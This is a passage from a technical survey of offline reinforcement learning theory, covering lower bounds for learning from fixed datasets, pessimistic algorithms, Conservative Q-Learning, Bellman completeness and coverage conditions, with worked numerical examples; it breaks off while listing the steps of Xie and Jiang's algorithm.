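Zanette's proof that better data do not always help assumes a setting more generous than sampling from any state and action. A helper knows every environment in the problem class and the learner's algorithm, but not which environment is the real one or which policy the learner must evaluate. The helper submits a list of state-action pairs all at once. For each pair, the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if from infinitely many samples. Repeating a query is therefore useless, so the bound is on the number of distinct pairs.

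The Q-function is linear, θ·φ(s,a), in a discounted problem. Each query gives one Bellman equation for θ. Stack the queried feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ, the features of the next states and actions as the rows of Φ⁺, and the rewards in a vector r. The learner then has to solve

(Φ − γΦ⁺)θ = r.

The helper chooses Φ, but the environment determines Φ⁺. Take two features and γ = 0.9, and suppose the helper queries the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the obvious choice in ordinary regression. Suppose both queries return a reward of zero and lead to the feature vector (5/9, 5/9). The rows of Φ − γΦ⁺ are then

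(1, 0) − (½, ½) = (½, −½) and (0, 1) − (½, ½) = (−½, ½).

Both equations reduce to θ₁ = θ₂, so every vector θ = (c, c) fits the data. Bootstrapping has removed all information about θ along the diagonal direction w = (1, 1)/√2. If θ has length at most 1, the value of an action with feature w can be anything from −1 to 1.

Some queries cannot be fully cancelled this way. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so after discounting, the next feature can cancel at most γ from a query's component along w. If a query x has x·w > γ, part of that component always remains. These queries form a small cap of the unit ball around w. With two features and γ = 0.9, seven queries spaced evenly around the unit circle would include at least one in the cap for every possible w.

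In higher dimensions the cap covers a tiny share of the sphere. Zanette's lower bound on the number of queries for policy evaluation is one divided by the share covered by the cap around w and its mirror image together. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 100 queries for three features, 1.3 billion for eleven and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for twenty-one. Zanette abbreviates the growth as (1/(1−γ))^d, which overstates it because the exponent in the actual bound is (d−1)/2. With fewer queries than the bound, no learner can guarantee, with probability above one half, an error below 1 on returns that lie between −1 and 1.

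The bound holds whether the helper picks state-action pairs or picks policies to follow. When the helper picks pairs, it holds even if every policy's Q-function is linear. The bound does not hold for a fixed horizon, where dH exact queries are enough.

### Why an adaptive learner succeeds

Zanette's example for policy optimization shows how much the order of events matters. In the starting state, one special action gives a reward of ½ and ends the episode. The other actions are the vectors a in the unit ball with no negative coordinates. Action a leads to a middle state with probability a·w/γ, capped at 1, where w is an unknown unit vector. Otherwise the episode ends. The same vectors are available in the middle state. In environment A, the vector actions never give a reward. In environment B, they give a reward of a·w − γ when this is positive.

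In B, the optimal value of action a is a·w. Outside the cap, this value comes from the chance of reaching the middle state, whose value is 1, and inside the cap the immediate reward makes up the remainder. Playing w forever gives a reward of 1 − γ at each step, for a discounted total of 1. The best return is therefore 1 in B, compared with ½ in A, and a learner can distinguish the two only by querying an action inside the cap.

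An adaptive learner first plays the d actions γeᵢ, where eᵢ is the i-th coordinate vector. Action γeᵢ reaches the middle state with probability wᵢ, so these d queries reveal w. The learner then plays w and sees a reward of either 0 or 1 − γ. This takes d + 1 queries in total, or 12 when d = 11. A learner that chooses all its queries in advance needs at least about 630,000 for the same problem.

An offline learner can also work out w from its records, so it knows which one further record it needs but can't collect it. A second round of data collection would solve this example, but two rounds aren't always enough. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) builds problems in which a whole subspace disappears instead of one direction. Each round of polynomially many queries only narrows down the subspace, and the number of rounds has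 to grow at least like log log d, where d is the number of features. For a million features, log log d is about 2.6, so the result matters more in theory than in practice.

These constructions need a very rich set of actions. The hidden direction can lie anywhere, and there is an action for every vector in the ball. Johnson and colleagues note that their bounds fail if the number of actions is finite. Zanette has a version with only 2d actions, but it rules out only errors below 1/√d. The examples also require the successors of all queries to line up along one hidden direction, and nobody has suggested why a natural environment would have this structure. Still, the result shows that a fixed dataset, however good, cannot always make up for the lack of interaction.

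### Logs from a policy, with few states

When there are few states and actions, Zanette's helper can query every state-action pair. But a hospital or a website can't place a patient or user in an arbitrary state. It can only follow a policy from the start and record what happens. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) ask how many episodes of such data are needed when the designer must choose the policy before knowing anything about the environment. The policy must also be memoryless, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state.

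For S states, A actions and horizon H, they prove that finding an ε-optimal policy with probability 1 − δ takes at least on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ)/ε²

episodes. The proof uses a combination lock, much like the chain of Guo and colleagues. Once the designer has fixed the logging policy, the proof picks an environment to defeat it. In each state of the lock, the action that the logging policy takes least often leads one state further, and every other action leads to a dead end. The least likely action has probability at most 1/A, so an episode opens the whole lock with probability at most A^(−min(S−1, H)). With four actions, eleven states and at least ten steps, that is one episode in a million. If the mean of the final reward is of order ε, either positive or negative, the learner needs about 1/ε² such episodes to find its sign.

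The uniform policy gives the lowest bound, because any other policy takes some action with probability below 1/A. Logging data with a good policy doesn't help either. If the prize is worth only 2ε, a policy that never opens the lock is already within 2ε of the best, but finding a policy within ε of the best takes as many episodes as before.

The learner can keep a separate number for each state and action, so no function approximation is involved. Such a table contains every possible Q-function and satisfies Bellman completeness automatically. Learning is hard because the logging policy almost never reaches the state that matters. If the learner could sample all 44 state-action pairs directly, a number of samples polynomial in S, A and the horizon would be enough, as earlier work on simulators had shown. A table is also a linear class with one feature per pair, so exponential bounds for linear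 classes follow.

Xiao and colleagues state a nearly matching upper bound for uniform logging, but its proof contains an error. It treats choosing a random action at every step as equivalent to drawing one deterministic policy at random for the whole episode. The two differ when an episode returns to a state. Suppose one action stays in a state and the other leads to a dead end. A policy that always stays will reach the tenth step in that state and stay again. Uniform logging does this with probability 1/1024, so the ratio of visit frequencies is 1024, but the proof bounds it by 4. The lower bound doesn't depend on this argument.

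The lower bound matters more in practice the more closely a real task resembles a lock. In a lock, a single mistake at any step rules out success, and the right action is always the one the logging policy is least likely to take. In the clinic with coin-tossing doctors, an untreated patient can still get treatment at the next visit, and the concentrability constant for "always treat" stays near 3 at any horizon. The assumption that the logging policy is chosen without any knowledge of the environment is also unusual. It fits a trial of a new treatment better than the records of experienced doctors.

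### Hidden states and loggers with a memory

Doctors do not see a patient's full state, and they take past treatments into account. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models the first fact by giving the environment a hidden state and showing the policy only an observation that depends on it. If we treat the entire history of observations and actions as the state, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the history, and the coverage ratio for whole histories equals the importance weight.

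Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, look for conditions on the hidden states that would avoid this growth. They require three kinds of coverage. The logger must give every action a probability that is not too small, the logged histories must point to each hidden state often enough (belief coverage), and later events in an episode must allow a reasonable guess at the current hidden state (outcome revealing).

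Under these conditions, it matters whether the algorithm is model-free or model-based. Zhang and Jiang define a model-free method as one that consults the target policy only on histories that occur in the log. They describe two target policies that agree except after an unbroken run of one action. If the logger picks between two actions uniformly at random, such a run appears about once in 2^H episodes, so a model-free method can't tell the policies apart, even though one returns 1 and the other 0. The environment in this example is known, so simulation would give both returns. A model-based method fits a model of the environment to the log and runs the target policy in that model. Zhang and Jiang prove that this needs only polynomially many episodes if the logger is memoryless, or if a single observation is enough for a reasonable guess at the hidden state. They leave open the case where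 the logger uses the history and the guess takes several steps of future data, and conjecture that it is intractable.

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, September 2026) proves the conjecture for the definition of outcome revealing that averages over the logger's past. Jajoo also verified the main theorem in the proof checker Lean. The example is a corridor with two lanes and H columns. Each action moves the agent one column forward. "Continue" keeps the agent in its current lane, the upper gate puts it in lane 0, and the lower gate puts it in lane 1. The learner sees the column and the actions but not the lane. At the end, the reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1, and 0 otherwise.

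The only unknown is where "continue" leads at the first step. It leads to lane 0 in environment A and to lane 1 in environment B. The target policy always continues, so its return is 1/4 in A and 3/4 in B.

The logger picks each action with probability 1/3 at first. After that, as long as it has never used a gate, it continues with probability 2/3 and uses each gate with probability 1/6. Once it has used a gate, it picks the most recent gate again with probability 2/3 and each other action with probability 1/6.

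A gate erases the effect of the first step. After it, the most recent gate determines the lane in both environments, and the rest of the episode has the same distribution in A and B. An episode is informative only if the logger continues all the way, which has probability

p_H = (1/3)(2/3)^(H−2).

That is about one episode in 7 at H = 4 and one in 22,400 at H = 24. Jajoo shows that estimating the return to within 1/8 with probability 1 − δ takes Θ((3/2)^H log(1/δ)) episodes, where Θ means the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor.

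All the coverage conditions nevertheless hold with constants that do not depend on H. Every action has probability at least 1/6, and each lane has probability at least 1/3 at every column after the first. Because the logger has memory, its next action is also a good clue to the current lane. A logger that recently used the upper gate is in lane 0 and will probably use that gate again. If a memoryless logger used the gates with fixed probabilities, its actions would carry no information about the lane. Only the final reward could, and later gates would usually have erased its connection to the lane. The outcome-revealing constant would then grow exponentially, which would make the problem visible. Jajoo's logger avoids this growth because its data are informative about the agent's current position, even though they don't show where the first step led.

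The best possible estimator is very simple. It discards every episode with a gate, counts ones and zeros among the final rewards of the others, and goes with the majority. Importance sampling gives nonzero weight to exactly the same episodes, so here its waste is unavoidable. Jajoo computed the number of episodes at which the best estimator is right 90% of the time, and then simulated 512 datasets of that size for each horizon:

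| Horizon H | Episodes for 90% success | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 | 10.2% |
| 12 | 1,110 | 10.2% |
| 24 | 143,982 | 9.6% |

At both H = 4 and H = 24, a dataset at the threshold size contains about 6.4 informative episodes on average. The simulations confirm the calculation but are not evidence about other environments. If the target policy collects the episodes instead, seven are enough at any horizon. Four are enough with the original logger if the learner sees the lane at the second column.

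One could object that the coverage conditions use the wrong state because they leave out the logger's memory. Adding that memory to the hidden state makes the logger memoryless. One of the enlarged states is "has never used a gate", and its probability falls by a third with each step, so belief coverage correctly fails. Jajoo makes this point too, and suggests that an analyst who knows what the logger remembered should check coverage with that memory included.

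### Who chose the data

The proofs differ most in who moves first.

| Result | Who fixes the data | What the learner receives | Growth of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanette | A helper who knows the problem class, before the real environment is known | Exact rewards and transitions at the chosen pairs | Exponential in d |
| Xiao and colleagues | A designer who picks a memoryless policy, before the environment is known | Complete episodes with visible states | A^min(S−1, H) |
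| Jajoo | The author of the proof, who designs logger and environments together | Complete episodes with hidden lanes, and both candidate models | (3/2)^H |

A different logger would remove the difficulty in Jajoo's example, as would a few well-placed records in that of Wang and colleagues. Zanette's proof and the one by Xiao and colleagues rule out any such remedy chosen in advance, because every plan fails in some environment. Still, each environment has a plan that works, and someone who knew w or the combination of the lock could easily find it. Real logs fall between these two cases, because the people who made them usually knew a good deal about the environment but were not trying to help a later analyst.

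The proofs also differ in the concentrability constant C. In Zanette's optimization example, any dataset smaller than the bound misses the cap for some w, and C is infinite for the best policy for that w. In the lock, C is A^min(S−1, H) under uniform logging. Neither result therefore shows that learning is hard when C is small. In Jajoo's corridor, C is at most 12 for the target policy if one counts lanes and actions, but evaluation is still exponentially hard because the learner cannot see the lanes. If one counts whole histories instead, the ratio is about 22,400 at H = 24.

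## Proofs with only the best policy covered

Full coverage requires data on the consequences of bad decisions, and most real logs contain little such data. Experienced doctors avoid treatments they expect to do harm, and shops rarely display products they expect nobody to buy. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) calls full coverage "evidently prohibitive in practice", particularly when there are many states or actions.

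Assuming that the data cover one good policy is more realistic than assuming full coverage. Foster and colleagues proved that realizability is too weak even under full coverage, so results under partial coverage have to assume more about the function class. They also need a different kind of algorithm, one that avoids relying on estimates the data barely support.

### A rarely tried action

The problem already appears with a single decision. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 records are of action 1. With probability 1/4, the single record of action 2 shows a reward of 1, and a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward wrongly chooses action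 2. A larger log does not prevent this error if some action remains rare. For every log size from 500 up, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data on average, yet this learner's expected loss is close to 0.3.

Pessimism means choosing the action with the best value under the worst case that the data still allow. Here one subtracts from each average a penalty of

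√( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where A is the number of actions, N(a) the number of records of action a, and δ the accepted probability of failure. With δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.06 for action 1 and 2.04 for action 2. The learner compares 0.44 with −1.04 and picks action 1. Action 2 could overtake it only with at least 13 successes in a row, which has a probability of about one in 67 million.

With enough records, the loss is at most 2√(C log(2A/δ)/N), where N is the size of the log and 1/C is the share of the best action in the data. The bound doesn't depend on how often the other actions occur. It also holds for the loss relative to any other action, with C defined by that action's share. Pessimism keeps the learner from overrating rare actions, but it doesn't help the learner discover good ones. If action 2's true mean reward were 0.9, the learner would still choose action 1 and lose 0.4.

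For sequential problems with S states and a separate value estimate for each state and action, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a pessimistic method needs on the order of SC/((1−γ)⁵ε²) records, where C is the concentrability constant of the best policy alone. A bound for function approximation has to avoid this dependence on S.

### Pessimism about whole value functions

Counting records is useless when hardly any state appears twice. Xie and colleagues instead ask which functions in F are compatible with the data. For a policy π, let L(f′, f) be the average over the records of

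( f′(s,a) − r − γ f(s′, π(s′)) )².

For each policy π, the algorithm keeps the set F_π of functions f in F for which L(f, f) exceeds the minimum of L(f′, f) over all f′ in F by no more than a small tolerance. Subtracting the minimum removes the variance term that biases direct minimization of the Bellman error, but only if F contains T^π f, so the method needs completeness. The algorithm scores each policy by the lowest value that any function in F_π gives it at the starting state, and returns the policy with the highest score.

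Suppose every F_π contains the true Q^π. Then the chosen policy's return is at least its score, which is at least the score of any other policy π. The score of π is below its true return by at most the spread of values in F_π. The chosen policy's return is therefore below that of π by at most this spread, which depends on how well the data determine the value of π. Taking π to be the best policy shows that only the best policy needs coverage.

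The formal guarantee assumes that F contains Q^π for every policy π in a class Π, and that F is complete under every T^π. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of records needed to come within ε of a policy with coverage constant C is of order

C log(|F||Π|/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²).

This holds for every policy in Π at once, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. The exact search is impractical for large classes, but Xie and colleagues also give a version that repeatedly minimizes a loss. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from preferences instead of recorded rewards, is based on Bellman-consistent pessimism.

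### Density ratios in place of completeness

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) avoids assuming completeness by modeling how often a policy visits each state and action. The unknowns are the density ratio w(s,a), which concentrability bounds, and a value v(s) for each state. The algorithm maximizes reward over w, with v as the Lagrange multiplier that rules out visit frequencies no policy could produce. A penalty of strength α keeps the visit frequencies close to the data's. The function classes only need to contain w and v for the policy that is best under this penalty, and the data need to cover that policy.

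The drawback is a slower convergence rate. Coming within ε of the best penalized policy takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ records. Coming within ε of the best policy without the penalty requires α to shrink along with ε, which raises the bound on the number of records to order 1/ε⁶. Halving ε then multiplies that bound by 64, compared with 4 for the method of Xie and colleagues.

Zhan and colleagues use a three-state example to show why the penalty is needed. In state A, action L leads to state B, which is worth 1. Action R leads to state C, where one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The data include both actions in A but never state C. All three states have optimal value 1, so L and R are equally good for someone who knows what to do in C, but only L is safe for the learner. Without the penalty, the algorithm's objective is the same for L and R even with infinite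 data, so it can choose R even when its value function is exactly right.

### Four functions and a hidden partition

Many practical methods approximate only Q⋆, the Q-function of the best policy. The guarantee of Xie and colleagues does not apply to them, because it needs Q^π for every policy in the class. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, proved that it is not enough in general for F to contain Q⋆ and be complete under T, and for the data to cover the best policy. The same conditions on F are enough when the data have full coverage, and Golowich and Moitra (2024) showed that partial coverage is enough for linear classes.

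Their environment starts in a state with actions u and v. One of these pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in a group W_A. The other pays 1 with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in a group W_B. Each group has m states, and nothing marks which group a state belongs to. From there, a single action with no reward leads from W_A to a final state s_A and from W_B to a final state s_B. The last choice is among x, y and z:

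| Final state | Version | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | x is good | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| s_A | y is good | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| s_B | x is good | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| s_B | y is good | −2 | 0 | 1 |

There are four families of environments, because either u or v can lead to W_A and either x or y can be the good action. Each family includes an environment for every way of dividing the 2m middle states into two equal groups.

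The best policy takes the action that leads to W_B, then takes z, for a return of 3/2 + Δ. The behavior policy takes u and v equally often and always ends with z, so it covers the best policy with constant 2. It never takes x or y.

Both final states and all middle states have optimal value 1, so four candidate functions are enough. Each gives value 1 to every middle state. They differ in which of u and v has value 3/2 + Δ (the other has 3/2), and in which version of the final rewards they contain. One Bellman step from either version of the final values gives 1 at every middle state, and one more step gives one of the two candidates for the start. The class is therefore complete and contains Q⋆ in all four families.

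In s_A, guessing between x and y yields −1/2 on average, so z is the sensible choice for the learner in both final states. If the learner chooses z at the end, the route through W_A yields only 1/2. A learner that can't tell which of u and v leads to W_B loses (1+Δ)/2 on average.

The learner can find out in two ways. It can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. With Δ = 0.001, being right 90% of the time takes about 1.6 million records of the first step. The learner can also look for a middle state that follows u or v in one record and precedes s_A or s_B in another. One match is enough, but the records are separate transitions and matches are rare. With a million middle states, a 50% chance of a match takes about 830 records of each step. With a trillion, it takes about 830,000.

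To bring in the accuracy ε, Liu and colleagues put a new state in front from which episodes enter this problem with probability 4ε and otherwise earn nothing. Only a fraction 4ε of the data is then informative, and the number of records needed is at least of order

(1/ε) · min( √S, 1/Δ² ).

Complete episodes would reveal the answer, since each shows where its first action led. For trajectory data, Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the middle layer about H times, using a device from Jia and colleagues. At each repetition, one action keeps the episode in its group. The other incurs a penalty of 2 and jumps to a random state in either group. The behavior policy chooses each with equal probability. A single jump erases the effect of the first action, much as the gates do in Jajoo's corridor. With H = 24, only about one in a million episodes that enter the hard part never jumps. The lower bound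 becomes min(2^H, √S, 1/Δ²)/ε, divided by a polynomial in H, and the coverage constant is still at most 4.

In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the learner fails because it can't estimate a return. Here the optimal return is 3/2 + Δ for all four candidates, so the learner needs no data to determine it. The optimal values of u and v are also known to within Δ. Confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ ordinarily lowers the return by only Δ. In this example it lowers the return by about 1, because the nearly optimal action leads to a state where the learner avoids, as too risky, the choice needed to achieve that nearly optimal value.

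The example does not contradict the earlier guarantees, because their assumptions would reveal which states belong to which group. Under the policy that always ends with z, states in W_A are worth 0 and states in W_B are worth 1. A class that contains this policy's Q-function in every environment needs a different function for each division into groups, so log |F| is roughly proportional to the number of states. The density ratio of the best policy also depends on the group, and is 0 on W_A and 2 on W_B. The example also requires the groups to be arbitrary. If images of the middle states showed which group they belonged to, a classifier trained on the recorded moves to s_A and s_B would solve the problem.

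### Separating estimation from decision

Suppose the data have narrowed F down to a set of plausible candidates for Q⋆. A common rule takes the candidate with the lowest optimal value and follows its best action. Liu and colleagues show that this rule can do badly, using an example with a single choice between actions x and y. One candidate assigns x and y values of 1 and 0, and the other assigns them 0.49 and 0.51. The rule selects the second candidate and plays y, which loses 1 if the first candidate is correct, while playing x would lose at most 0.02 under either candidate.

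The method of Xie and colleagues would choose x here, because it compares the worst cases of policies. Over many steps, however, a set of candidates for Q⋆ doesn't directly give the value of an arbitrary policy. Liu and colleagues therefore consider every environment M whose optimal Q-function is among the candidates, and choose a policy, possibly at random, that does well against all of them. Let D(f, M) be the square of the expected sum of f's Bellman errors in M along the path of M's own best policy. For any weight η > 0, the expected loss of their algorithm is at most

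Dec(η) + η · max_f D(f, M⋆),

where M⋆ is the true environment and f ranges over the candidates. The second term is the estimation error. The first is the decision complexity,

Dec(η) = min_ρ max_M { J_M(π_M) − E_{π∼ρ}[J_M(π)] − η max_f D(f, M) },

where ρ is a distribution over policies, J_M the return in M, and π_M the best policy for M. It measures how much the learner must risk losing in some plausible environment, after a discount for environments that fit the other candidates poorly.

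In the four-function example, a wrong candidate is off by Δ on one reward and otherwise correct along the best path, so the estimation error is at most Δ². But Dec(η) is at least (1+Δ)/2 − ηΔ². With Δ = 0.001, Dec(η) falls below 1/4 only when η reaches about 250,000, and the loss is then small only if the data almost rule out the wrong candidate for the first step.

Liu and colleagues give three conditions that keep the decision complexity under control:

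- **Value gap.** In every state, the best action is better than the others by at least Δ. Together with completeness, and with η tuned to a known Δ, their bounds imply that on the order of C H⁵ log|F|/(Δ²ε²) records are enough. This has the same dependence on Δ as the lower bound. The algorithm also works without knowing the gap, at a worse rate in Δ.
- **Regularization.** The return includes a penalty of strength α for departing from a reference policy. The number of records then grows as 1/ε², where an earlier analysis by Uehara and colleagues, which measured reward without the penalty, had 1/ε⁴.
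- **Curved decision boundary.** With continuous actions there is usually no gap, because a slightly different action is almost as good. It is enough that any action with nearly the best value also has nearly the same features as the best one, and that actions with similar features have similar consequences under every policy. If Q⋆ is linear and the available feature vectors form a circle, for example, the loss in value grows with the square of the distance from the best action.

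The actions u and v violate the last condition as badly as possible, because their values are almost equal but their consequences are opposite. Regularization also rules out the example. If the reference policy ever plays x or y, the best penalized policy does too, so the data no longer cover that policy. If the reference policy always plays z, then s_A and s_B have values 0 and 1, so the candidate functions have to reveal the groups.

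The estimation error can be controlled under any of three conditions. Under completeness, it is of order C H³ log|F|/n for n records. A class containing the best policy's density ratio gives a similar 1/n rate. The third condition is low Bellman rank, meaning that Bellman errors have a low-dimensional structure, but it also requires pairs of independent transitions from the same logged policy and a special form of coverage. Without either of these, the sample size can be exponential in H even with a constant value gap. Any condition on the decision side can be combined with any on the estimation side, which gives nine combinations, seven of them new.

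Liu and colleagues have no matching lower bound to show that their decision complexity is the right measure, and solving the minimax problem exactly is computationally difficult. A more practical limitation is that the data must cover the best policy itself. Suppose u gives reward 1 with probability 0.6 and v with probability 0.5, wherever they lead. The gap is now constant, but if u leads to W_A, the best policy ends with x or y, which the data don't contain. The best covered policy goes through W_B and plays z, and the learner still can't find that policy without a match. Under the stronger assumptions of Xie and colleagues, a learner can do nearly as well as any covered policy.

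### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine published in 2020, is one of the most widely used baselines in offline reinforcement learning. In the form that Liu and colleagues analyze, it picks the function f in F that minimizes

average of [ f(s) − f(s,a) ] + λ · average of [ squared Bellman error ],

where both averages are over the records and f(s) is the value of state s when f's own preferred policy acts there. The first term lowers the value of actions missing from the data relative to recorded ones, and over a whole episode this pushes down the estimated value of the starting state. CQL therefore acts like the rule that trusts the candidate with the lowest optimal value, without ever listing the candidates.

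The lower bound means that Q⋆ in the class, completeness and coverage of the best policy cannot by themselves guarantee that CQL works. With a penalty of strength α for departing from a reference policy, they can. Liu and colleagues prove this for data whose state frequencies are consistent from step to step, and it is the first such guarantee for CQL beyond tables. Up to constants, the loss in penalized return is at most

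(H⁴/α²) · ( λH² log|F|/n + HC/λ ).

With the best choice of λ, this takes on the order of C H¹¹ log|F|/(α⁴ε²) records. The bound is polynomial but far too large to predict performance, since H¹¹ is 100 billion when H is only 10 steps. Weakening the penalty by making α ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 10,000.

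## Guarantees: which added conditions make learning feasible

The penalty behind CQL's guarantee is one of several conditions that exclude the hard examples. Others restrict the data, the function class or the environment. Most of them work by controlling the Bellman error of the estimate q̂ at each step,

bₕ(s,a) = q̂ₕ(s,a) − (T^π q̂ₕ₊₁)(s,a),

which is the gap between the estimate and what one Bellman step from the next estimate gives. Adding up these gaps along an episode cancels all the intermediate estimates and leaves

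estimated return − true return = Σₕ E[ bₕ(s,a) ],

where the expectation is over the states and actions that the target policy visits at step h. So Bellman errors add up over the horizon and do not multiply. If their root mean square on the data is β at every step, and concentrability holds with constant C, the estimated return is off by at most H√C·β. For "always treat" in the clinic, with C about 2.9 and three visits, a β of 0.01 means an error of at most 0.05.

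A guarantee of this kind requires both small Bellman errors on the data and data that represent the states the target policy visits. The example by Wang and colleagues lacks this coverage because its data leave out the sum states. A fitted linear function can therefore have tiny Bellman errors on every record but large ones in those states. Even with good coverage, small Bellman errors are hard to achieve, because random transitions make the squared gap on the data overstate the true error.

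Policy optimization works similarly, with T in place of T^π. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the loss of a learned policy by its squared Bellman error, assuming concentrability. The bound involves the states that the learned policy visits as well as those that the best policy visits, so without pessimism the data must cover whatever policy the learner returns.

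### Data close to the target policy

One condition allows errors to multiply across levels but keeps each factor close to 1. Wang and colleagues' bound on the squared error of least-squares policy evaluation is proportional to C₁C₂⋯C_H/√N, where Cₕ is the shift factor at level h and N is the number of records per level. If every factor is at most 1 + 1/H, the product stays below 2.72 for any horizon H. With a factor of 1.1 at each of 50 levels, the product is about 117. Because the bound shrinks only as 1/√N, offsetting that product takes almost 14,000 times as many records.

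This is one of the few conditions an analyst can check. The analyst computes the two covariance matrices that define Cₕ from the log and the target policy. Cₕ is the largest eigenvalue of one relative to the other, or 1 if that eigenvalue is less than 1. The check does not test realizability, which the bound also assumes.

For discounted problems with linear Q-functions, *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which two standard methods, including fitted Q-iteration, work. Let Σ be the feature covariance of the data, and let Σ′ be the average of φ(s,a)φ(s′,π(s′))ᵀ, which pairs current features with next-step features. Each round of fitted Q-iteration multiplies the error by the matrix γΣ⁻¹Σ′. The method works if all eigenvalues of this matrix are below 1 in absolute value, but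 its variance grows exponentially with the number of rounds if any exceeds 1 in absolute value.

The other method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), skips the rounds and solves

(Σ − γΣ′)θ = E[ φ(s,a) r ]

directly. Besides an invertible Σ, it needs only that the matrix on the left be invertible, which is a strictly weaker condition. When that fails, no estimator from a broad class based on such averages can succeed, even with infinite data.

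Two earlier examples show the difference. In the two-state process of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, with equal numbers of records from both states, Σ is 2.5 and Σ′ is 3. Fitted Q-iteration diverges when γ is above 5/6, but LSTD solves (2.5 − 3γ)w = 0 and gets the right answer, w = 0, unless γ is exactly 5/6. In the example by Amortila and colleagues, Σ is γ² and Σ′ is γ, so LSTD's equation becomes 0·θ = 0 and both methods fail.

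Passing the eigenvalue test does not guarantee a usable estimate, because the error bound for fitted Q-iteration also contains the norm of a matrix P that adds up the squared effect of all rounds. The 50-state example of Wang and colleagues can be written as one linear problem with a separate block of features for each level. In this form it passes the test because nothing is left to propagate after ten rounds, but the norm of P is about 350,000 for the policy that always takes a₂. Perdomo and colleagues show that the norm is never much larger than 1/(1−γ) under low distribution shift or completeness. An analyst can also estimate the norm from the log.

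### A complete function class

Under Bellman completeness, every regression has a right answer inside the class. Only ordinary statistical error remains, and its mean square shrinks roughly like H² log|F|/n when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Together with the bound H√C·β, this gives a requirement of order

C H⁴ log(|F|/δ)/ε²

records per step. With C = 5, ten steps, a logarithm of 20 and a tolerance of 1 on returns between 0 and 10, that is about a million records per step, ignoring constants.

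The two-state process, where both states lead to the second, also shows that adding a single function can destroy completeness. The class containing only the zero function is complete there. If we add the function g with values 1 and 2, one Bellman step turns g into the constant 2γ, which is not in the class. Adding that constant doesn't restore completeness, because the next step gives 2γ², and so on without end. At γ = 0.95, we would have to add more than a hundred constants before they fall below 0.01.

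A linear class is easier to make complete in this example. Its one feature takes the values 1 and 2, and adding a constant feature makes the class complete because it then contains every function on the two states. In a large environment, each added feature can require another, so some researchers try to learn features that make the class nearly complete.

Completeness holds automatically in a linear MDP, where expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. It also holds in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In other settings, an analyst can refute completeness but not confirm it. The analyst picks a function f from the class F, computes the targets r + f(s′, π(s′)), and fits them with F and with a much richer class. If the richer class predicts held-out targets clearly better, T^π f is not in F.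 Otherwise, completeness may still fail for another f in F.

Exact completeness is too much to expect, so it matters how fast the guarantee degrades as completeness fails. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure the violation by the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest distance from T f to the closest function in a linear class, over all f in that class. Earlier work had shown that under full coverage, fitted Q-iteration loses at most a polynomial factor times this error. When the data cover only one good policy, Golowich and Moitra's algorithm loses an amount proportional to the square root of the error. For example, an inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 adds 0.01 to the loss, before the other factors.

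No algorithm can improve on the square root, even with two features, two steps and four actions. A simplified version of the proof has two actions at the last step, with features of roughly (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The learner can determine the reward weight on the second coordinate from the data, but not whether the weight on the first is 1 or −1. A policy that picks between the two actions at random earns 1 on average either way. But the second coordinates differ by a tiny amount, and which action has the larger one depends on a state that the learner can't predict. Compared with choosing at random, always taking the action with the larger second coordinate gains almost nothing and can lose about 1.

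Choosing at random avoids this loss, so the full construction adds states where the second coordinates differ by up to the square root of the inherent error, and choosing at random also incurs a loss. The comparison policy in this proof is not the best one in the environment. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss relative to the best policy can be kept proportional to the inherent error itself.

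### Coverage of every single transition

Xie and Jiang's algorithm in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* needs no completeness but makes a stronger demand on the data, known as pushforward concentrability:

P(s′|s,a)/μ(s′) ≤ C_S for all s, a and s′.

The probability of starting in any state must satisfy the same bound, and in every state the data must include each action with probability at least 1/C_A. The bound on transitions limits the probability of each one, whereas ordinary concentrability limits how often a policy reaches a state overall.

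The algorithm compares candidates for Q⋆ in pairs:

1. Round the values of two candidates f and f′ to a grid.
2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if f gives them the same rounded value and f′ does too.
3. Apply one Bellman step to f, averaging the targets r + γ max f(s′,a′) within each group, and measure how far f moves.
4. Give f the largest such distance over all partners f′, and select the candidate with the smallest score.

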